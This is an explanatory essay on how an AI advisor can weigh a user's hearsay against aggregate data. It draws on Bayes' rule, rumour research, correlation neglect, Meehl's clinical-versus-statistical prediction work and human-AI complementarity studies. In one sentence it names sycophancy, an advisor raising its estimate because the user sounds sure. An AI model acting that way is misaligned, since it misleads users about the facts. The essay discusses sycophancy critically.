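# When an AI advisor should defer to what its user has heard from other people

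## What the advisor knows, what the user has heard, and how to combine them

An AI advisor is a system, today usually a chatbot built on a large language model, that a person consults before making a choice. Much of its advice rests on aggregate data, meaning records of many past cases from which a model or formula predicts a new one. The user may also have informal social knowledge that no dataset contains, such as a colleague's remark, an impression from a visit, a firm's reputation in the trade, or an early hint that things are changing. When this knowledge conflicts with the data, as it sometimes does, the advisor has to decide how much to change its advice. Loan officers, nurses and campaign managers faced the same problem with formulas and surveys long before chatbots existed.

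Suppose a woman who runs a furniture workshop asks an AI advisor whether to sign a one-year contract with a timber supplier. The advisor has records on several thousand firms similar to the supplier in accounts, size and age, and 5% of them failed within a year. That 5% is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among similar cases, before considering anything particular to this one. Then she adds that a friend of a friend says the supplier is about to collapse.

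She is the advisor's principal, the person it works for and who acts on its advice. The advisor can defer to her in belief, by adopting her estimate of the facts in place of its own, or in decision, by letting her choose whether or not it shares her estimate. Suppose another supplier would cost her 15,000 more over the year, and a failure in mid-contract would cost her 100,000 in lost orders. Signing then has the lower expected cost as long as the risk of failure is below 15%. But if she explains that a single stoppage would close the workshop for good, even a 5% risk may be too much, and the rumour hardly matters. The advisor can accept her refusal and still put the risk at 5%. Her refusal would be an override, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation, but it wouldn't mean that either of them had the facts wrong. The advisor should not raise its estimate because she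 sounds sure, since that would be sycophancy, which means giving a user's view more weight than the evidence for it warrants.

An advisor can sensibly let someone make a choice even when it would not adopt that person's estimates. Suppose that about 60% of the suppliers to which the workshop's old buyer gave a 75% risk of failure did fail. An advisor that knew this would treat his 75% as 60%, but it would still do better to let him choose than to choose from the base rate alone.

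The story about the supplier is hearsay, somebody else's claim heard at second or third hand. If the owner had visited the yard and found half the racks empty, she would have a first-hand impression. Retelling could not have distorted it, but she may misread it, since racks also empty before a stocktake. A weak signal is a small change that could be the start of something, such as the supplier's first request for payment in advance. It is useful because it can show this month's trouble, which last year's accounts cannot. Lenders use the term "soft information" for information that is hard to put into numbers, such as a borrower's reputation. Hearsay, first-hand impressions and weak signals can all be soft information.

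### Weighing one report

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer to how much a report should move an estimate, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 5% risk means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the workshop owner would hear that a supplier is near collapse about 40% of the time if the supplier is failing, and about 5% of the time if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is then 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 19, which is a risk of 8/27, or about 30%.

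That is twice the level at which she should go elsewhere, but the supplier is still more likely than not to survive the year. An advisor that simply adopted the friend's belief would therefore give the right advice while being badly wrong about the facts. With these costs, any report with a ratio above about 3.4 changes the choice, so it matters a good deal whether the 8 is right.

The ratio depends at least as much on how often the owner hears collapse stories about sound suppliers as on how often word leaks from collapsing ones, though most people judging a rumour think mainly about the leaks. If she hears such stories about 20% of sound suppliers instead of 5%, perhaps because the whole timber trade is nervous this year, the ratio drops to 2 and the risk to under 10%, so she should sign.

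Under the definition adopted in *Rumors during organizational change* (2013), a rumour is an unverified statement that circulates among people and bears on what they should do. Such a statement may still be true. Merger rumours can be checked, because a takeover bid either arrives or does not. *Rumor Has It*, by Ahern and Sosyura, traced 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011 back to the first newspaper article and found that a public bid followed within a year in 167 cases, or one third. A rumour's strength as evidence depends on how much it changes the odds, so a kind of rumour that is usually wrong can still be strong evidence about a rare event. If, for illustration, one such firm in twenty would attract a bid in an ordinary year, the rumour would raise the odds of a bid from 1:19 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 9.5.

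The source's motive matters because it changes how often the story is told about sound firms. Newspapers want readers, and the rumours that Ahern and Sosyura collected were disproportionately about famous firms. Of the rumoured targets, 15% appeared on lists of the world's most valuable brands, against 1% of the firms that buyers actually pursued. Rumours about such well-known firms came true less often. In the supplier's case, the source with a motive might be a rival's sales representative or a former employee with a grudge. Listeners may miss such a motive, because a rumour is often attributed to a "friend of a friend" whom, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, they take to be both real and disinterested.

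A source's access to the facts affects both halves of the ratio. The supplier's bookkeeper would know of a collapse early and would seldom imagine one. Among the merger stories, those that mentioned a price, discussed possible bidders or described advanced talks came true more often, as did those by reporters who specialised in the target's industry. Articles full of words like "maybe" and "appears" came true less often. Workplace rumours seem to be more accurate still. According to RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, studies that surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals found most workplace rumours to be about 95% accurate. Access surely explains some of that gap, since staff can see whose desk is empty. Memory may also explain some of it, because the respondents were recalling rumours from their own experience and a false one is easy to forget.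 Either way, the advisor should ask the workshop owner how the first person in the chain came to know, and whether the story contains a detail, such as an unpaid invoice, that a stranger could not easily invent.

The advisor should also consider how many people a claim passed through before it reached the user. *Heard it through the grapevine* (Amble, 2011) reports a Kellogg School of Management study in which rumours came to be taken as facts because people did not pass on how certain they were. This can lead to a bank run, as it did in Aichi prefecture, Japan, in December 1973. Three schoolgirls on a train joked that a job at a local bank was "dangerous", meaning that robbers might come. One of them asked a relative whether the bank was dangerous, the relative asked another, and by the fourth day the question had become a statement about bankruptcy. Depositors withdrew about two billion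 yen from a sound bank. Police later traced the rumour's whole route.

Retelling can make a story weaker evidence. Suppose the ratio of 8 holds for the first teller's own words, and each retelling has a one in twenty chance of turning a harmless remark into a collapse story. After one retelling, the story arrives for about 43% of failing suppliers and 10% of sound ones, a ratio of 4.4. After two, it arrives for 46% and 14%, a ratio of 3.2, which puts the risk at 14.5%, just under the owner's threshold. The ratio falls because the story is told about more of the sound suppliers. Retelling does not always distort. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour and found no sign of distortion as it spread. An advisor should therefore take a long chain as a reason to ask questions rather than apply a fixed discount for each retelling,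 which would be falsely precise.

Even when people repeat stories accurately, they choose which ones to repeat. They are more likely to pass on a striking story about a timber merchant than the news that it has paid its bills, and they do so more when they are already uneasy. In *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed senior communications executives about rumours they had dealt with, and the results confirmed earlier findings that uncertainty and anxiety play a part in rumour activity. The same worry leads the owner to consult the advisor, so the advisor never sees a random sample of what people have heard about suppliers.

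The correction is to ask how probable it was that *somebody* would bring her such a story. Suppose she has thirty contacts in the trade, and each has a 5% chance of telling her a collapse story if the supplier is failing and a 1% chance if it is sound. One contact chosen in advance would carry a ratio of 5. But the chance that at least one of the thirty speaks up is 79% for a failing supplier and 26% for a sound one, a ratio of 3. And if she can say that exactly one spoke and the other twenty-nine had nothing to report, the ratio is about 1.5, because silence from people who would have known is evidence too. (The figures treat the thirty as independent, which trade gossip seldom is.)

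### Several reports, one source

Now a second friend tells the workshop owner the same thing. If the two friends learned of the trouble separately, one from the supplier's bank and one from its haulier, the ratios multiply, so the odds become 64 to 19 and the risk 77%. If both are repeating what one man said at a trade fair, the risk should stay near 30%. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating reports that share a source as independent, and so counting the same evidence twice. Here it would raise the estimated risk from about 30% to 77%.

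Independent confirmation can make a conclusion much more likely. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that one person in a thousand has. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which rises to 83.1% if the other independently flags the patient too.

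A second person's word adds less when it comes from the same source as the first. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) describe a case where two friends both predict a storm. The first friend moves the listener's belief from 50% to 68%. The second moves it to 82% if each friend saw a separate weather report, and to 76% if both saw the same one. The second friend still adds something in the shared case because agreement makes it likelier that both passed the report on correctly. But the report itself is right only 80% of the time, so belief can't rise above 80% however many friends repeat it. Likewise, in the supplier's case, a second friend helps to establish that the man at the trade fair did say it, but not whether he knows anything about it.

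Pilditch and colleagues also describe a harder version, in which the listener never meets the two friends and hears only from a third, Danny, who has spoken to both. An AI advisor is usually in the listener's position, and a user who types that "everyone in the trade says so" is in Danny's. The strength of Danny's testimony depends on whether he noticed that the two friends shared a source and allowed for it, so the listener has no way to calculate it. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that nobody can, in general, know the strength of such testimony accurately.

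For rough work there is a formula. Take k estimates of equal quality, whose errors all have correlation r with one another. The error variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single estimate, whereas with independent errors it would be 1/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten reports with r = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent reports, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r, which is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that, in general, dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

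The formula is meant for numerical estimates, but as a rule of thumb an advisor can raise the likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number of reports. Two friends with r = 0.5 count as 1.33 reports, which turns the ratio of 8 into 16 and the risk into 46%. Ten such friends count as fewer than two reports and bring the risk to about 70%. An advisor that instead multiplied ten ratios of 8 together would put the odds that the supplier will fail at more than fifty million to one.

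### When the advisor already has part of the story

The rumour and the data can also reflect the same events. Perhaps the man at the trade fair owns a sawmill that the supplier paid two months late. If the credit records behind the 5% already include that late payment, multiplying by 8 counts it twice. The advisor needs a ratio that compares failing and sound firms *with the same records*, and it may be much smaller than 8.

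Amin and colleagues model a person who has some information, receives a signal from an AI and then decides. The marginal value of information is how much the AI's signal, used perfectly, would reduce the person's expected loss beyond what the person's own information already achieves. Even a very capable AI has a marginal value near zero if it has read only what the person has read. The model also includes information overlap. It treats the world as a large stock of small, independent cues about an unknown number. The person and the AI each have some of these cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each party's precision (the inverse of its error variance) grows with the number of its cues.

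A person who combined the two perfectly could never lose by listening. Amin and colleagues therefore add correlation neglect by assuming that the person treats the AI's signal as wholly independent. The gain from listening then equals the signal's marginal value minus the loss from misusing it, so the gain can be negative.

When the overlap is below one half, listening to the AI helps however weak it is. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, which the paper calls impairment, and only a sufficiently precise AI improves them. Once the AI is precise enough, it does better alone, because the careless person only makes its answer worse. Between these two levels of precision, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which is called human-AI synergy, or complementarity. For example, if the prior knowledge and the person's information each have a precision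 of 1, the formulas for an overlap of 0.67 give impairment until the AI's precision reaches 0.68, synergy from there to about 1.10, and a case for automation above that. With an overlap above 0.75, there is no synergy at any level of AI precision.

The workshop owner's case reverses the roles, because the AI receives the human's signal, but most of the algebra still applies. The relevant quantity is now the marginal value of her hearsay given the advisor's data, and the overlap is the share of *her* cues that the advisor already has. If the overlap is below one half, the advisor gains by listening to her even if it neglects the correlation between her information and its own. If the overlap is above one half, such an advisor gains only if her information is precise enough, and the required precision rises with the advisor's own. For example, if the prior has a precision of 1, the advisor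 has a precision of 4 and the overlap is 0.7, her information needs a precision of at least 2 to do more good than harm. A strong advisor that neglects correlation should therefore be wary of a vague report that mostly repeats the file, but it can welcome an equally vague report about something the file leaves out.

Amin and colleagues show that overlap, as they define it, stays roughly constant as AI improves, because a better AI picks up familiar and unfamiliar cues in fixed proportion. From the advisor's side, however, the overlap grows. As the AI collects more of the cues within its reach, it holds a growing share of what the user knows, until the user's only advantage is in cues the AI cannot reach, such as the remark in the car park or the look of the yard. On this model, better advisors should give less weight to users' opinions about published matters, but they still have reason to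 ask about unpublished ones.

The swap has other limits. The experiments on correlation neglect were done on people, so they don't show whether language models double-count in the same way. The model's cues are also honest and unselected, unlike a rumour.

### Why good forecasts are not enough

Suppose the owner stops passing on gossip and gives her own estimates of the chance that a supplier will fail. Suppose also that over the years both her estimates and the advisor's have proved calibrated, meaning that 20% of the suppliers that either of them rates at 20% fail, and so on. Even then, it isn't safe to average the two estimates or to go with whichever is more confident. The table shows ten suppliers in each of two imaginary towns, with the same forecasts in both towns and both parties calibrated in each.

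| Advisor's figure | User's figure | Suppliers | Failures in the first town | Failures in the second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 60% | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the advisor and the user each predict failure whenever their own figure exceeds 50%, each gets seven of ten right in either town. Averaging their figures gets eight right in the second town but six in the first, which is worse than either of them alone. Following the more confident party gives the same results as averaging. In the first town, the suppliers in real trouble are the ones that only one of them suspects, which could happen if some failing firms keep the problem out of their accounts and others hide it from their staff. The advisor and the user can't tell from their forecasts which town they are in.

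Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is general. They consider any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction, with the minimal requirement that it never do worse than the *least* accurate party. Only rules that in effect always follow the same party meet this requirement. The proof constructs a counterexample for every other rule. Such a rule goes against the advisor on some combination of probabilities, and one can construct a set of cases in which the advisor is right on that combination while everyone stays calibrated. One can construct a similar set for the user, and when the two sets are combined, the rule is less accurate than both the advisor and the user.

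The theorem has one exception: if a calibrated party is completely certain, the other can safely defer, since no further information could change a true certainty. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may be far off in the cases where the other party disagrees. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious errors. This is similar to correcting a formula because of a broken-leg cue, a rare fact about one case that the formula does not contain and that plainly overturns its prediction. The owner would have such a fact after seeing bailiffs change the supplier's locks, but not after hearing something from a friend of a friend.

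*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. It considers a decision-maker who knows how good each source is but nothing about how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best guaranteed result. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the decision-maker should follow the single best source and ignore the rest. An owner deciding whether to sign with a supplier that will either fail or not faces exactly this problem. Adding a third action, such as placing a small trial order, changes the result. The problem then splits into two steps, whether to deal with the supplier at all and whether to go beyond a trial, and each step may rest on a different source. A rumour too weak to rule out the supplier may therefore still be a good reason to start with a trial order.

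This is consistent with the calculation that gave 30%. The ratio of 8 is a claim about how her reports and the outcomes are related, and anyone who knows it has exactly the information that the theorem assumes is unavailable. But the advisor will usually have only guessed the ratio.

This problem has partial solutions. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) shows that a long run of calibrated forecasts can be informative even without outcomes. In its example, one forecaster gives a one-third chance of rain for the first two thirds of a period and a two-thirds chance for the rest. A second gives a two-thirds chance for the first third of the period and a one-third chance afterwards. If both are calibrated, it cannot have rained at all in the middle third, which neither forecast shows by itself. This method does not settle the matter for the two towns, because their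 forecasts match line by line.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely gain from an AI of unknown quality. An advisor faces the same problem with a new user. The person is guaranteed to gain if the AI's signal is known to have at least some minimum strength and the two parties' errors are not positively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the person's own signal is weak enough. Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between the errors of human forecasters and those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. The high correlation on ForecastBench makes it less likely that a person's opinion about public affairs will improve a model's forecast. It is weak evidence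 about the value of private information such as the sawmill owner's unpaid invoice, which was never in the news.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, emphasize the individual case. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that can use details of the situation as well as the two answers. With such a rule, synergy depends on whether one party can spot and correct the other's errors. For the advisor, this means checking the story itself, such as who saw the invoice and whether the late payment is already in the file.

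Failing that, the advisor needs the user's track record. A list of her successes is not enough, because anyone who repeats enough rumours will sometimes be right. The record must also include the suppliers she had heard nothing about, and give the advisor's own earlier risk estimate alongside each outcome. Otherwise the advisor cannot tell whether her stories add anything to the data. Suppose the record covers 100 suppliers with similar credit records, of which five failed, and she had reported a collapse story about two of those five and about five of the 95 survivors. The likelihood ratio is then 7.6. One story fewer among the failures would make it 3.8, and one more would make it 11.4, so the risk for the timber supplier could be anywhere between about 17% and 38%. Most small workshops will deal with fewer than 100 suppliers in a generation.

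## Clinical against statistical prediction, and the broken-leg exception

Unlike a small workshop, clinics, colleges and parole boards make the same kind of prediction hundreds of times, and researchers can check later what happened. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. To predict how each would do, he counted how many of 21 facts about them, such as the offence and the sentence, were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

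Psychologists call the psychiatrists' method clinical prediction. A person thinks about the facts, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. Statistical or actuarial prediction applies a fixed procedure to the facts, such as an equation or a table. The two methods differ in how they combine facts, but both can use any kind of fact. A nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" can go into an equation, and a clinician can interpret a test score intuitively. Hearsay can therefore be an input to a formula as well as an alternative to it.

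Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared the two methods in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The exception later turned out to rest on a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. Meehl thought it too early to state a general law, because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

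### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl's book also contains the best-known argument for overruling a formula. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. From facts such as occupation and age, it gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going on Friday. If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stand by the 84%.

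Grove and Meehl explain why this exception is sound. The cast is an objective fact that anyone can confirm. Its effect is nearly certain, and predicting it takes only common knowledge about broken legs, without any theory of cinema-going. The equation leaves out such injuries because they are too rare for researchers to have included them. They still matter, because many different rare facts may together affect a sizeable share of cases.

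The new prediction depends on how likely the reported fact is to be true and on how much it matters if it is:

chance of going = (chance the report is true × chance of going if it is) + (chance the report is false × 84%)

If a cast rules out the cinema completely, a report of one needs only a 41% chance of being true to make the professor more likely to stay away than go. A much more reliable report can change the prediction less. If a colleague is certain that the professor is tired this week, but tired professors still go 70% of the time, the best prediction is still that the professor will go. An advisor should therefore first consider how much the prediction would change if the report were true. If the workshop owner hears second-hand that bailiffs have changed her supplier's locks, it is worth visiting the yard, because the answer will settle the matter. If she hears that the supplier's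 director seems tired of the business, confirming it would hardly change the estimate.

Few facts about people are as certain, or as predictable in their effect, as a cast on a broken leg. When a parole board sets aside a formula because a prisoner has "turned a corner", both the change in him and its effect on reoffending are uncertain. In a 1957 paper on when to use our heads instead of the formula, Meehl argued for a high threshold for overriding the formula.

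### What 136 studies found

Grove and four co-authors later carried out a much larger comparison, published in full in 2000 and summarised by Grove and Meehl. It was a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and combines them. They looked for studies published in English since the 1920s in which people and a mechanical procedure predicted behaviour or something about health for the same individuals. They excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge hard cases but the formula had to predict them all. This left 136 studies and 617 comparisons.

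Grove counted each study once, using the median gap in accuracy between its clinical and mechanical predictions. A gap was decisive if it was at least about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. By this standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. Clinicians with more training or experience did no better against the formula than those with less.

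In most of these studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. The extra information often failed to help, even when it came from meeting the person. Interviewers for the Pennsylvania parole board, for example, had each prisoner's record and staff reports and then talked to the prisoner. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that none of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail on parole within a year. The highest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) did better, though still poorly, with a correlation of 0.22.

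In 1939, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students after interviewing them and reading an eight-page form that each had filled in, along with several test scores. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. For the women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades, and the equation's had 0.70. For the men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Grove and Meehl call the gap for the men significant, but in his 1954 book Meehl called the whole study a tie, which seems the safer reading with only 73 men.

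Of these examples, a 1936 comparison at Harvard comes closest to involving informal social knowledge. Three members of the freshman dean's office predicted the grades of 100 students using letters of recommendation, the students' own statements and news of their activities outside class. One did better than the formula, though not by a significant margin, and the other two did worse.

Grove and Meehl attribute the eight studies that favoured clinicians to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information. They were comparing two ways of combining facts, so the extra information complicated their comparison. But it is central to when an AI advisor should defer, because if some of those clinicians predicted better by using information that the formula lacked, deferring to them would have helped.

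Dawes and colleagues describe two likely cases from medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. In another, doctors who saw their patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' rule. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the doctors noticed something at the bedside that the formulas lacked, and that a better formula could include it. A later version, APACHE-III, did predict survival better than doctors, although this doesn't prove that it included what the doctors had noticed.

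When choosing the 136 studies, Grove left out any in which the clinicians and the formula each had facts that the other lacked. An AI advisor and its user are usually in this position. For example, the workshop owner has never seen the records of several thousand firms, and the advisor has never been to the yard. Dawes and colleagues mention one study, on chest pain and heart attacks, that apparently had this structure, and warn that such comparisons are particularly hard to interpret. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people combine facts badly, but much weaker evidence about how useful their additional facts would be to somebody who combined them well.

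### Why people see too many broken legs

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that people who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Grove and Meehl support this with simple arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no prediction. Wherever the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree:

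clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = share of cases in dispute × (2 × clinician's share of disputes won − 1)

A clinician is more accurate than the formula only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. One who disagrees in 20% of cases and is right in 45% of those ends up two percentage points less accurate. Since clinicians almost never do better than the formula, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from it tend to be mistakes. That is a little too strong for the 64 studies that ended in a tie, where the clinicians must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements.

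In most of these comparisons the clinicians were not deliberately overruling a formula, so a fairer test of overrides is to give people the formula's answer and let them change it. Meehl's book describes a study by Melton in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. When the counsellors knew an equation's prediction, their own tended to be less accurate, though the result was of borderline significance. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis on a personality test, and their judgements were less valid than the rule.

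Arkes, Dawes and Christensen tested the same idea with baseball. They asked people which of several players had won an annual award, and told them truthfully that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by using it every time. Dawes and colleagues admit that such tests cover only a few subject areas.

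One problem is that a striking fact about one case may be common among the others. Dawes found an example when he helped select graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The committee had agreed to consider only applicants whose grades and test scores passed a cut-off. Dawes secretly included some who fell below it but had a particular strength that their grades and scores didn't reflect. The other members didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The experiment measured how the committee would judge these applicants, not how they would have fared if admitted. Still, it shows that a special feature, like a rumour, is weak evidence if it is just as common in the cases that the formula gets right.

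Memory makes matters worse, because an override that prevented a mistake makes a better story than one that caused it.

Researchers have also studied where the errors arise by splitting people's judgements into a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder. Intuition about unusual combinations of facts should show up in the remainder. According to Dawes and colleagues, studies consistently find that only the weighted-sum part is related to the outcome. The facts in these studies were ones that a researcher could code and give to the judge, so the finding counts against a user who reads the same accounts as the advisor and gets a different feeling about them, but not against one who has been to the yard and may know something the accounts leave out.

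### Could the averages hide good exceptions?

Meehl worried that the comparisons might be unfair to clinicians. Little was known about how skilled many of them were, and only five of the early studies reported results for each clinician separately. Some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same cases they were then used to predict. Other features favoured the clinicians, who usually had more information and were often compared with formulas that used rough, unscientific weights. Even the best clinicians did not clearly outperform the formulas. Three of Melton's 14 counsellors were more accurate than the equation, but none significantly so.

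A more serious flaw in the parole studies is that nobody could learn whether the prisoners who were kept inside would have failed on parole. In Pennsylvania the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases, so the prisoners whom the interviewers thought most dangerous tended to stay in prison. The interviewers might have been good at spotting exactly those prisoners. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics must invent a new excuse for each study, even though the results are consistent across studies. That is a good defence of the record as a whole, but not of any single study with this flaw. Missing outcomes also make it hard to evaluate bail judges who overrule a risk assessment.

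Grove and Meehl concede that even a fair comparison of averages could miss valuable exceptions. Most disagreements between a clinician and a formula, they say, may arise because the clinician has weighed the same facts badly or inconsistently, rather than because of a broken leg. A few sound exceptions could then be hidden among many poor judgements. The table shows how this could happen in 1,000 imaginary cases.

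| Type of case | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 590 | 590 |
| They disagree over a broken leg | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| They disagree over the same facts | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 700 |

This clinician is right two percentage points less often than the formula, and is right in only 90 of the 200 cases where they disagree. Someone who followed the clinician in the 20 broken-leg cases and the formula in all the others would be right 716 times, more often than either. If the clinician stopped making exceptions for broken legs but kept weighing the other facts badly, the clinician's score would fall to 664.

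The improvement from 700 to 716 is about a sixth of the smallest gap that Grove's meta-analysis counted as decisive, so the meta-analysis would have recorded the study as a tie. A sample the size of Harvard's would have included two broken legs. Grove and Meehl called the existence of sound exceptions a very important question for research and, in 1996, knew of no study that addressed it. If such exceptions did turn out to exist, Grove and Meehl would teach clinicians to follow the formula in general and overrule it only in clear-cut cases. Testing for sound exceptions requires a complete record of overrides, in which people write down the reason for each before they know the outcome. A firm that logs every adjustment to its sales forecasts could make such a record.

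Counting correct predictions also treats every mistake as equally costly. For the workshop owner, turning away a sound supplier wastes 15,000, while turning away a failing one saves 85,000 (the 100,000 in lost orders less the extra 15,000). If she turned away six suppliers because of rumours and only one of them would have failed, she would be wrong five times out of six and still 10,000 better off. So even if overrides tend to be wrong, as Grove and Meehl conclude, overriding can still be worthwhile if it is right often enough for the costs involved.

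### Asking for the observation instead of the verdict

Dawes and colleagues propose a way to use what people notice without relying on how they combine it. If clinicians think a variable matters, researchers should add it to the formula and test whether it does. The variable can even be an overall impression, such as how much an interviewer liked somebody.

Older studies suggest that this can work. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings from the patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman chose the weights by judgement. For patients who went into remission, the scale's predictions were right 90% of the time and the psychiatric staff's 52%. For those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The staff's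 earlier prognoses probably influenced the later assessment of how patients had done, which would have raised the staff's figures.

In another study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of case interviews rated particular features of each case reliably, and a crude index made from their ratings correlated with the outcome at 0.52 in a new sample. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

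For an AI advisor, this is a reason to ask the owner what she saw or heard before asking whether she thinks the supplier will fail. The advisor can then combine her observations itself. But the statistical method needs many past cases in which someone recorded the same observation, and broken legs are too rare to supply them, so a regression equation has no term for a hip cast. A language model can at least draw on general knowledge of how a cast limits people's activities, so it can recognise that a broken leg matters even if no dataset of cinema visits includes one.

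### People working with AI

Melton also found that counsellors who predicted poorly did as well as the good ones once they could use the actuarial table. Counsellors predicted better with the table, but no better than the table did alone. Experiments on generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 peer-reviewed papers in which people worked with generative AI. The October 2026 results contain 1,955 measurements of how much better or worse people did with the AI than alone.

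They express the differences as Hedges' g, which lets them compare tests with different scales. To calculate g, they divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups, and apply a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 measurements from experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The average combination would then score higher than only about 36% of the better party's results. An earlier meta-analysis by the same authors, published in 2024 and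 mostly covering older kinds of AI, found a g of 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better party.

The second comparison is based on only 54 experiments, whose results vary widely. Removing eight outliers shrinks the −0.35 to −0.20. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also makes it slightly too high, because the higher scorer will sometimes have been lucky. Correcting either problem would probably still leave a loss.

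However, these experiments seldom test what a user has heard from other people, probably for practical reasons. To compare a person, an AI and the two together, researchers need a task with a known answer and the same materials for each. They often recruit online workers who have no connection with the case. Private knowledge differs between participants, and the researchers could not easily check it or work out how it changes the right answer. If they gave some participants a secret fact, they would have to decide how reliable to make it, and the result would depend heavily on that choice. Meehl similarly held that clinicians and formulas should be compared using the same data. This allows a clean comparison of judgement, but it excludes broken-leg cases.

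A loss of 0.35 is therefore a good reason for an advisor not to give way when the user only reads the shared evidence differently, but it provides little evidence about a user who has a new fact. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report how results varied with whether the person knew something the AI did not. The closest influence they report is division of labour. The combination's performance relative to the better party was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation between experiments that also differed in other ways, but it is consistent with having the user supply observations and the advisor supply the estimate.

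### Should the AI's answer replace the user's reasons?

Philosophers ask what people should do with their own reasons for a belief once they have found an authority more reliable than they are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the term "artificial epistemic authorities" for AI systems that play the role of a human expert. Lange defines AI Preemptionism as the view that a user should treat the output of such a system as a pre-emptive reason, which replaces her own reasons instead of being added to them. On the rival view, the total evidence view, the output is one more piece of evidence, perhaps very strong, for the user to weigh with everything else she knows.

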